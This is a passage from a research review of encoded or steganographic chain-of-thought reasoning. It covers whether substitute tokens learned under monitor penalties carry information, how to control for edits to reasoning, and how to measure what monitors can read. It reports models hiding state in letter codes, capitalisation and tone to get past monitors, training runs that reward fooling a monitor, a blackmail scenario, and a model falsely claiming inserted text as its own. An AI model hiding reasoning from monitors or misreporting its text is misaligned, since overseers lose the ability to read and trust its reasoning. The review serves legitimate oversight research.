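Restating the task raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models, more than the entire original effect. The seventh, Mistral-Medium-3, lost 5.4 points. The word-count code did not significantly beat the matched prompt in any model. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-nano had clearly done better with the code than with the original prompt, but their scores with the code were within a point of their scores with the matched prompt.

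DeepSeek-V3-0324 shows how the original comparison can mislead. Its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.4% with the first-letter code, but it rose further, to 67.6%, with the restatement alone. The replication's text lists only two models in which the original effect reappeared, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 would be a third by the replication's own significance test.

Attempting a code can also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2-0905 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.5 to 9.8 points lower with the first-letter code than with the matched prompt. A code could therefore carry information that a model uses, even if the model scores no higher than it does with the matched prompt.

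### The gain that remained

The first-letter code beat the matched prompt by 4.7 points in Qwen3-235B and by 4.4 points in GPT-5-nano. Picking the two best of seven models tends to exaggerate their gains, so Schulz and colleagues retested both with about 1,000 samples at each sequence length and a larger pool of questions. The gains remained, at 5.3 and 3.7 points respectively.

They then checked whether the code could explain the result. If a model had tracked the direction through its sentences, a reader with the codebook should be able to recover the states from them. In the larger test, decoding gave the right state 33% of the time for Qwen3-235B and 10% for GPT-5-nano, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores can fall below guessing because the models rarely began a sentence with anything that stood for north or south. Decoding only the sentences that did begin this way hardly helped.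 For Qwen3-235B, it recovered the full sequence in at most 8.8% of the three-move problems, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model also wrote about 4.5 such sentences per answer whether it had three states to record or twelve.

They also compared answers only among problems of the same length, since short problems are easier both to encode and to solve. Answers with more accurate traces were no more likely to be correct. The estimated slopes were 0.05 for Qwen3-235B and −0.18 for GPT-5-nano, and both confidence intervals included zero.

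The regression is weaker evidence than the failed decoding, and on its own it could not have ruled out the code. The interval for Qwen3-235B's slope extends to 0.41. If the slope measures how much the chance of a correct answer rises between a wholly wrong trace and a wholly right one, a slope of 0.41 and an average trace accuracy of 0.33 would account for more than 13 percentage points, well over the observed gain.

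Writing more text might also have produced the gain by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Schulz and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B on twelve-move problems, where its gain was largest. They asked for a natural answer followed by the final direction, without mentioning a code. Like the substantivity measure, this control keeps text unrelated to the task. Accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 49.9% for the matched prompt and 58.3% for the encoding prompt, so room to write did not produce the gain.

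How the gain changes with problem length is less reliable evidence. Qwen3-235B gained 2.9 points on three-move problems and 8.3 on twelve-move problems, as one might expect if an external record helped more when there was more to track. But it already solved 87% of the three-move problems with the matched prompt, which left little room for improvement. The gain removed about 22% of errors at three moves and 17% at twelve. In GPT-5-nano the gain shrank with length, although the trend was not statistically significant.

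Schulz and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the instruction to encode every move made the models go through the moves one at a time, even though they did not write the code. That would be a kind of internalised reasoning, but nobody has tested this explanation. They suggest checking whether answers are correct more often when they contain more sentences that attempt the code.

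### A gain that was large enough

Schulz and colleagues also report a much stronger result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model tracked a two-state variable through 24 steps while listing attempts at the packing problem from the earlier training runs. It recorded each state by including or omitting the first item in a packing. It got the final state right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately.

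The baseline is no better than guessing, and the gain of 46 points is more than five times the largest gain that restating the task produced in the replication. Decoding the packings also recovered the correct state at all 24 positions, so they contained the record that the explanation requires. The encodings of eight other models on the same task all fell to chance accuracy before the end.

The comparison still lacks a length-matched control. A list of 24 packings gives a model many more positions for computation than an immediate answer does, which could help on a parallel task like this one. The researchers could have asked GPT-5.5 to list packings that encode nothing and then name the final state. If its accuracy had stayed near 50%, the extra positions could not explain the result. The researchers also injected errors only into the records of models they had trained, not into GPT-5.5's.

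GPT-5.5 also produced a smaller gain that is easier to doubt. On ten-step problems, it hid the states in the capitalisation of ordinary answers, and all 49 outputs that the monitor did not flag ended with the right state. Without reasoning, it got 45 out of 50 right, which left room for only five more correct answers. The p-value for the difference is 0.023. If eight models had no real gain and each had one independent test, there would be about a 17% chance of at least one p-value that low.

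### When a model notices an edit

Editing the tokens tests them more directly than comparing prompts does, but researchers usually assume that the model treats the edited text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text into the model's side of the conversation. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

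Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective questioning, it identified 95% of the insertions presented as its own reasoning. The researchers put these insertions in the visible response, inside a block marked as thinking, because they could not prefill the model's actual reasoning.

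In the main test of inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its original preference 48.6% of the time. In about half of those cases, it then claimed that the inserted text was its own. A model may therefore have resisted an edit even if it doesn't report tampering.

Wang and colleagues also found that an unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to flag the text, while unwelcome content mainly made them return to their original answer. A wrong R or L in an otherwise normal coin list matches the model's style, so if this pattern carries over from preferences to calculations, we should expect the model to correct the error without comment more often than it flags it.

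Small technical artefacts can also reveal an edit to the model. In one experiment, the software inserted hidden formatting tags into another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and how often it disowned messages changed substantially after the researchers removed the tags. Anyone who edits a chain of thought should inspect the exact text that reaches the model.

Open models seem less able to notice changes to the reasoning they are given. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) modified half of the chains of thought they gave to four large open models. When warned of possible changes, the models generally detected them only slightly more often than chance, and the difference was often not significant. Without a warning, they did not mention changes as large as the loss of the second half of the reasoning.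 They were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

The models found a reworded or deleted step only a few percent of the time on one set of questions, even when Napa and colleagues told them what kind of change had been made. The models located an irrelevant inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. In another experiment, they did worse than chance at detecting an inserted sentence that was related to the problem but did not follow from the previous step.

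In one of the few cases where a model detected rewording, the reasoning had used nearly the same phrase for every answer option, and the model picked out the one that broke the pattern. A code such as a list of coin states is even more regular, so an edit that disrupts its format should be easier to notice than one that only replaces one valid letter with another.

### When a model repairs an edit

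A model can also recover from an error without reporting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. They scored the reasoning's conclusion separately from the final answer.

Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on the harder MATH500. On GSM8K, they corrected the mistake in writing less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in writing more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases. It still gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in 20.1% of GSM8K cases and 10.8% of MATH500 cases. Without an inserted mistake, such mismatches occurred in at most 1.9% of each model's runs.

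Judged by the final answers alone, the inserted mistakes would have seemed to have no effect in these cases, even though they carried through to the end of the written reasoning. An injection test should therefore score the values written after the mistake separately from the final answer.

Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on newly written problems, so memorised answers cannot explain all of it. The pattern also persisted when they hid the question, and when they made the answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the reasoning. They conclude that the models detect and correct the mistake internally. But written reasoning often repeats the numbers in a problem, so hiding the question may not have stopped the models from solving the problem from scratch.

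In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine open models, including false mathematical facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations from each altered text and counted a recovery if at least five gave the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time, and the smallest model did worst. The rates are high partly because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved. The same concern applies to a penalised model that scores 98% on its task, since it already solves nearly every problem.

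The recovery often required extra text. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer than the original in eight of the nine models. A correct step written by another model changed the length by less in each of those eight, from almost nothing to a 14% increase. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either change, so length was little help in detecting recovery there. If an answer stays the same after an edit but the reasoning grows more than it does after a harmless edit, the model has probably corrected for the edit.

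When a model writes no extra text after an injected error, it's hard to tell whether it repaired the error or ignored it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations in their error-injection experiment. "Silent bypass" meant that the model ignored the error, and "self-correction" meant that it detected the error and recovered. Across four versions of the sorting instructions, the share of unaffected continuations labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, while the number of continuations that followed the error stayed the same. Two people applying the written definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so a precise definition helps. But the definition covers only what the model writes, so a model that silently recomputes a value would count as bypassing the error.

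Models do not always recover from errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models reached the right solution less than 40% of the time even when they were shown where the error was. These were ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whereas the models that often recovered in the experiments by Phan and von Recum and colleagues had been trained specifically for reasoning. Researchers should measure the recovery rate of the model they are testing, on the task they are studying, and place some errors beyond the three to four steps that models in the earlier injection test could recompute.

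### When the edit itself causes the change

An edit can also lower accuracy without removing any information. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the edit that lowered accuracy most consistently was a paraphrase that preserved the meaning of the reasoning. The paraphrasing model had removed most expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Normally, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter reasoning than before, and three of those shortened it by about 60%.

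The models had apparently continued in the more confident style and checked their work less. If rewording lowers accuracy, it may have destroyed a code in the original wording, but it may also have reduced this checking. A paraphrase that keeps the expressions of doubt would help distinguish these explanations.

Unfamiliar text can also have too little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning and measured how often its decision changed. Sentences they had written themselves, or copied from other chains of thought, had effects close to zero. They then sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept one that expressed the intended idea. Sentences chosen this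 way had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a passage matters, because a model may ignore or overwrite text that it would not have produced. For a one-letter code, though, editing and sampling can give identical text, so the later computation starts from the same tokens whether a researcher types L or the model samples it. To test for this effect, a researcher could record how likely the model was to write each inserted letter at that point and see whether the answer follows the letter less often when the letter was very improbable.

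Controls for the coin code can separate the effect of a letter's meaning from the disruption caused by changing it. The empty prefix in the coin-flip test cannot separate these effects. Forcing the correct letter would separate them only partly, because the model would usually have written that letter anyway, while a wrong letter is both false and unexpected.

A control edit that changes one letter but keeps the reasoning true would help show whether an answer changes because the new letter is false or because it is unexpected. On the reading of the code in which S means an unchanged side, the model would normally write S if the coin was on heads and the next flip left it there. Replacing S with R keeps the coin on heads, while replacing it with L puts the coin on tails. Both edits replace one letter with another that the model would not normally have written. If L reverses the answer and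 R does not, the replacement of an expected letter cannot explain the reversal by itself. The probabilities of R and L would still need checking, because one might be much less expected than the other.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* applies the same idea to hidden values. Just before a small Qwen model named a candidate answer in its reasoning, the researchers replaced its hidden values with those from just before it named a different candidate. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases. It still named the original candidate in 98.2% of cases when the replacement came from another mention of that candidate, and in 99.0% when the researchers used random noise of the same size as the swap.

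When the replacement hidden values came from a random point in the same text, the model named the original candidate only 52.4% of the time, but it named the candidate used in the main swap 8.6% of the time. So the random values often disrupted the model without making it name the candidate from the main swap. Counting only how often the original mention disappeared would have made the random replacement look about two-thirds as effective as the real one.

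### Positive controls

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. A positive control checks this by applying the same method to a case where an effect should appear. If the test finds none there either, its null result is not evidence that a token has no effect.

An experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* failed such a check. The researchers had trained a probe to read from a model's hidden values which candidate it favoured. To test whether those values controlled what the model did, they used steering, which here meant pushing the values in the direction that should shift the probe's reading to another candidate. As a positive control, they steered at the point where the model was about to write its answer. Steering should have changed decisions there if it could change them anywhere, but it changed none of 400 answers.

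The intervention was active, since at other positions it changed the model's next token in 20 of 400 cases. But it might have been too weak, or the probe might have found a direction that the model does not use. The researchers had decided beforehand that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no causal conclusion. Without the check, they might have taken the unchanged answers as evidence that the hidden values had no influence.

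They also tested how small a signal their probe could detect. On one reasoning task, the probe recovered the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% from guessing. When they added an artificial trace of the correct answer to the hidden values, accuracy was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. Any natural signal of the same kind was therefore probably weaker than the weakest trace they added. On a second task, the probe did no better than guessing with the trace at a tenth of full strength, so finding nothing there would have been much weaker evidence that no signal existed. Researchers therefore need to repeat the sensitivity check on every task.

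For a substitute code, a simple positive control would be to leave the coin's starting side out of the prompt and supply the state only through a forced first letter. The model could then get the answer only from the letter and the remaining flips. If its answers did not follow the letter, the test could not detect dependence, perhaps because the model cannot decode its own letters or because the incomplete question disrupts its reasoning. If its answers did follow the letter, the researcher could put the starting side back in the prompt and force a wrong letter. If the answers then stopped following the letter, that would suggest that the model was relying on the prompt, rather than that it could not use the forced letter.

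The analysis also needs a check. A researcher could take the answers from unedited runs, reverse a known fraction of them as if they had followed a false letter, and see how large that fraction must be before the change is statistically detectable. With 320 problems, this would give a limit on how much dependence the experiment might have missed.

The following table matches the main rival explanations to their controls.

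| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding prompt explained the task better | Matched prompt: the same task information without a request for a code | Accuracy is still higher with the code |
| Writing more gave the model room to compute | Length-matched text that contains no record of the task | Accuracy stays at the level of an immediate answer |
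| Prefilling any letter disrupts the model | Correct-code prefill: the true letter for each problem | Accuracy stays normal with true letters and falls with false ones |
| The edited text was unfamiliar | Equal-sized harmless edit: an equally unexpected token with the same meaning | The answer changes only when the meaning does |
| The model depended on its written states just as much without the penalty | Unpenalised model: the same training and edits, with the ordinary words allowed | The two models follow false states at clearly different rates |
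| The answer stayed the same because the model repaired the edit or the test was too weak | Positive control: the same edit to a value the model cannot get from the question | The answer follows the edited value in the control |

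## Carrying information and being unreadable are different properties

A substitute token could pass all of these controls and still be easy to read. Prefilling, error injection and swaps measure how a token affects the model that wrote it, and ordinary words can pass them too. In Jia and Mu's experiment, for example, Gemma reasoned in ordinary language and usually followed an altered step to a wrong answer on the harder arithmetic problems.

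Reasoning can also be easy to read and still leave out how the model reached its answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily an unaided person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they accounted for the final answer). On short programming tasks, a model rewarded only for passing the tests it could see produced chains of thought that scored 4.00 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage.

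The table shows the combinations of the two properties. Here, a token is "readable" if an English speaker who has seen the question could understand it without a codebook.

| | Readable | Not readable without a codebook |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer depends on the token** | Nicknames such as "Addy" for Addison (a positive result reported without details); "tumpsus" for "tumpus" (untested); look-alike H and T (untested) | R and L for heads and tails (tested at the first entry, in one model); the codes that Schulz and colleagues taught (tested, with results that varied by model) |
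| **Answer does not depend on the token** | "times", `\cdot` and the look-alike asterisk (untested); "answer" for "ground truth" (untested) | Nonsense written under a legibility penalty (no test of individual tokens) |

The rows for the untested substitutes are guesses based on what each token contributes to the reasoning. For example, "Tumpsus" names the category whose rule comes next, while "times" repeats information already in the question. The table omits the pair S and D from the other coin runs because its row and column both depend on what the letters mean.

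Which column a substitute belongs in depends on the reader. For a string-matching monitor, every substitute in the table belongs in the right column. Much of the argument over whether models have learned steganography comes from this choice of reader.

### The dispute over "steganographic"

Skaf and colleagues call the coin code steganographic because the monitor they chose cannot detect it and the model's answer depends on it. The best reason for this definition is that something can only be hidden from a particular observer. A developer who relies on a monitor has the same problem whether the model got past it with an ingenious code or a synonym. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* argues, about its own results, that it ultimately matters whether a model can learn to bypass its monitor rather than whether it can learn "pure" steganography.

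The definition is too easy to satisfy. "Times" is hidden from a monitor that looks for an asterisk, so it would count as steganographic if the answer turned out to depend on it, even though its meaning is plain to any reader. The post acknowledges that synonyms and misspellings rely on the ordinary meaning of the language, and it treats only the coin codes as candidates for the pure kind. Skaf and colleagues also describe the replacement names as steganographic, but their paper doesn't test whether the answers depend on them.

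Schulz and colleagues reserve the word for a chain of thought that reasons about one topic while appearing to reason about another. They call the coin experiment "encoded reasoning" and describe it as illegible but unconcealed. Elsewhere they say that the reasoning in that paper "stays legible". These descriptions conflict if they refer to the same text, but each fits some of the substitutes. "Times" is legible, while R and L are illegible until someone works out what they mean. None of the substitutes resembles reasoning about something else, and a person who sees "L, L, R" may not know what the letters mean but can see that they need explaining.

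Their strongest argument for the narrower definition is that one ability is much harder to learn than the other. With supervised fine-tuning, every model they tested learned to calculate in an openly strange code within 200 training steps. Learning to calculate inside an ordinary-looking answer took between 900 and 10,200 steps in six cases, and in several others the model never learned it. If both abilities count as steganography, readers could mistake a result about the easy one for evidence that models have the hard one.

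A reader of the original post objected that the coin code is not exactly steganography because it has no private key, so a monitor could in principle discover the rule. The published example supports this. A monitor that has seen the question can work out that the coin was on heads, tails, heads, tails, tails and heads, and compare those states with the model's entries, S, L, R, L, S and R. Both Ls fall on tails, both Rs fall on heads, and S appears only where the side did not change, so six lines are enough to suggest the whole codebook. This would be harder in a realistic case, because the monitor would usually not know the true intermediate values.

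The same reader suggested that S and D in the other runs might just mean "same" and "different", and that the model itself might have noticed this if someone had used it as the monitor. The first suggestion is more plausible because the post reads S in the R/L model as "same side as previous". *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) also lists S and D as abbreviations of those words, but gives no new evidence.

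Reading the transcripts should be enough to work out what the letters mean, without any intervention. If S means heads and D means tails, each letter matches the "same" or "different" reading only when the coin was on heads before that flip. With six random flips, the two readings give the same six letters in one problem out of 64 on average, so a handful of transcripts should be enough to tell them apart. If the letters do mean "same" and "different", they are plain abbreviations, not a private code.

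The two camps hardly disagree about the facts for R and L. The banned-string monitor misses the letters, a person could decode them with some effort, and the text is not written to look innocent. "Load-bearing private code" describes the result without implying that the model disguised its reasoning.

### Measuring what a reader can get from the text

Readability can be measured separately from whether the model uses its text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues start from mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question X, a chain of thought Z and an output O, it is

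I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. If a model given some question is equally likely to answer "Heads" or "Tails", and its working always settles which, the working carries one bit about the answer.

Replacing every "Heads" with R and every "Tails" with L leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the letters distinguish the same cases, as long as the model responds to them as it did to the words. Mutual information calculated from the model's own probabilities therefore doesn't show whether the working is in a private code or plain English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues draw a related conclusion about monitoring. If the working carries no information about the output, reading it cannot help a monitor predict the output, but even highly informative working may be useless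 to a monitor that cannot interpret it.

They call the second problem the information gap. Let π be the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs after the working, and q a monitor's prediction of those outputs. The gap is the average, over questions and chains of thought, of

Σ π(o | x, z) log [π(o | x, z) / q(o | x, z)],

where the sum runs over the possible outputs o. Suppose the coin model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.98 after writing its letters, while a monitor that can neither read the letters nor follow the flips gives it 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the gap is 0.86 bits. It is zero if the monitor's prediction matches the model's. The model itself would have no gap as a monitor, which supports the suggestion from the reader of the post.

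Both quantities can mislead on the coin task. A monitor that works out the coin's final side from the prompt will predict the answer well and have almost no gap, even if it can't read a single letter. Mutual information can be low even if the model relies on every letter, because it is measured across the different chains of thought the model might write for the same question. A model that is right 98% of the time gives nearly the same answer whichever one it writes, so its working can carry at most 0.14 bits about the answer by this measure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues say that a chain of thought the model needs for its task must have positive mutual information with the output. But if a model always writes correct working and answers correctly, its answer to a given question never varies, so the mutual information is zero even if the model needs the working.

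#### An attempt to provoke unreadable reasoning

In one of their experiments, the two measures diverged. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, while a larger model, the monitor, read its working and judged whether it would lead to the right answer. They rewarded the trained model for answering correctly and for making the monitor expect a wrong answer. With only these rewards, it learned to leave out steps. The monitor rejected nearly all of its working, and the trained model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

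The researchers then added a reward for mutual information, calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. A private code would have been the ideal strategy, since the model could have used it to solve the equation while the monitor understood nothing. Five runs gave mixed results:

- One model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote clear working, with almost perfect accuracy.
- Three models partly succeeded at both tasks. They left out fewer steps and sometimes wrote a mistake that they then ignored, such as a square root where the solution needed a division.
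- One model had by far the highest mutual information and a very high rejection rate, but its accuracy collapsed.

In the published example from the last run, the model turns 93u − 100 = 8735 into a story in Korean about the cost of travelling between cities. It then gives the correct answer, 95, without doing any algebra. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues describe this run as extreme steganographic reasoning.

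The run shows that text can be informative to the model that wrote it even when a monitor finds no valid solution in it, but the run is weak evidence of a working private code. Each rejection by the monitor was a prediction that the answer would be wrong, and the model mostly gave wrong answers, so many of the rejections must have been correct. Korean is also an existing language, and the paper reports that the monitor could read the existing languages its models used. In the example, the monitor objected that the story contained no steps. Nobody tested whether changing a detail of the story would change the answer.

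The experiment also explains why a reward for informative reasoning may not keep it readable. The reward discourages a model from leaving information out, but a model can earn it with a private code as well as with plain words. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, calculating the mutual information from another model's probabilities instead, so that only reasoning the other model can interpret would earn the reward.

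#### Comparing two readers

A more direct approach is to give the same text to two readers and compare how much it helps each. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues use the model that wrote the text and a second model of similar ability that does not know the code. Each has to answer immediately, both with and without the text. They define the normalised steganographic gap as 1 − *B*/*A*, where *A* is the amount the text raises the first reader's accuracy and *B* is the amount it raises the second's. A gap of zero means that both gain equally, and a gap of one means that the second reader gains nothing. Subtracting each reader's accuracy without the text removes the part it could achieve alone.

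The test used coin problems and models trained to write particular code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The outsider was a model trained on the same task without a code. Its gains in the table are calculated from the published gaps.

| Code | Gain for the model that wrote it | Gain for the outsider | Normalised gap |
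|---|---|---|---|
| Sun / Moon | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Sun or East / Moon or West | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |

The outside model was clearly worse at using the code words, but the code may not explain the whole gap. That model gained only about 35 points from its own uncoded working. If it had gained as much from the Sun and Moon text, the gap would still have been 0.30. Its gain may have been small because its uncoded working was less accurate, or because it started from a higher score without any text.

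How well an outside reader understands a code also depends on how long the reader thinks. When the researchers forced two untrained readers to write more before answering, the gap for the Sun and Moon code shrank, and the readers stated the correct meanings of the words more often. R and L might likewise become readable with more thought. But the test is weak evidence about whether readers can follow the middle of the chain, because the last code word is enough to give the answer.

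It also depends on what the reader wants to know. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the words of a solution with a simple letter-substitution cipher but left the numbers alone. Readers could still use the text to predict the answer to a math problem, but they had trouble detecting sentences in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated. If this carries over to multiplication, a reader who can't decipher the substitute for "times" may lose almost nothing, because the digits are still there.

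In a loan experiment, a substitute carried information in a readable form. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, but the researchers penalised explicit mentions of nationality and rewarded the model for writing more positively about Welsh applicants than about English ones. Given the summaries, both the trained model and an untrained one predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy. The tone evidently conveyed some of what explicit mentions of nationality would have, and any capable reader could use it. Neither model could recover the nationality from the summaries, so a reader could predict the decision without knowing the reason for it.

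### Proposed tests for the untested substitutes

Each test proposed below changes a substitute that arose under a penalty and checks whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes as the new text implies.

#### Multiplication: change the sign, then a digit

43 × 27 can be split into 40 × 27 = 1080 and 3 × 27 = 81, which add up to 1161. A researcher could cut the working off just after the first equals sign, change the operator and let the model continue. Changing it later would prove little, because the model would already have written 1080.

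| Working up to the cut | If the model relies on the sign | If the sign is inert |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times 27 = | 1080, answer 1161 | 1080, answer 1161 |
| 40 plus 27 = | 67, answer 148 | 1080, answer 1161 |
| 40 blick 27 = | Frequent errors | 1080, answer 1161 |

The row with the invented word matters because a wrong sign can mislead a model even if it could work out the operation without any sign. If the model writes 67 after "plus" but 1080 after "blick", it uses a sign when one is present and otherwise infers the operation from the question. In that case "times" was redundant, and banning the asterisk would have removed nothing the model needed.

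In a separate test, the researcher would restore "times" and change the partial product from 1080 to 1090. A model that uses the written digits should answer 1171. Larger numbers would make a better test, because a model can easily recompute small products. The most likely result is that the answer depends on the digits but not on the sign.

#### Names: exchange two characters

Testing the substitute names requires a question whose answer differs between two characters. Suppose Gabriella sees a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Addison then moves the key to a shelf. Asked where Gabriella will look for the key, the model should answer the drawer. A model avoiding the penalised names might write that Gabby saw the key in the drawer and left, and that Addy moved it to the shelf. The researcher would swap the two nicknames, cut the reasoning off before its conclusion and let the model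 finish. The answer should change to the shelf if the model relies on the nicknames, and remain the drawer if it goes back to the story.

As a control, the researcher could consistently replace both nicknames with new ones, such as "Gabs" and "Ads", which should not change the answer. The swap also has to cover every reference to the two characters, including their real names. In the experiment by Skaf and colleagues, the use of real names fell quickly but then settled at an intermediate level, so a chain of thought may contain both a nickname and the name it replaced.

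Some of the published substitutes did not distinguish between characters. In some cases the model wrote "Raz" in place of the characters' names, and in an early run it wrote "j" for both Julia and Joshua. If every character in a story is "Raz", the name cannot record who knows what, so the model would have to get that from the surrounding sentences or from the story. Other substitutes are distinct but can be hard for a reader to trace. "Addy" obviously means Addison, but the published extract identifies "Mr. green" only as the hotel's manager and does not give his name in the story. A nickname test should therefore report results separately for each kind of substitute.

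#### Any code: translate it back

To translate the published coin example, a researcher would replace S, L, R, L, S, R with Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails, Tails, Heads and ask the model for its answer. Replacing each letter with a fixed word would not work, because S stands for whichever side the coin was already on. The answer should remain "Heads". If the researcher then swaps Heads and Tails throughout the translated sequence, the answer should become "Tails", unless the model ignores the sequence.

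To check more than the last entry, the researcher could translate only the first three entries and let the model write the rest. The outside reader should see both the original and the correct translation. If the translation doesn't change the model's answer but helps the outside reader much more than the letters did, the letters carried information that the outside reader could not read.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues have done something similar with a code that a model had been taught. They trained a small model to reword the Sun, East, Moon and West texts, rewarding it when the outsider gained more from the new version and penalising it when the original model's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap while preserving the original model's gain. A rewording model trained only to keep the task solvable and the answer unchanged helped the outsider much less. But a rewording model could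 earn the full reward by stating the final side in plain words and leaving the earlier entries in code, so a researcher would still have to check the translation line by line.
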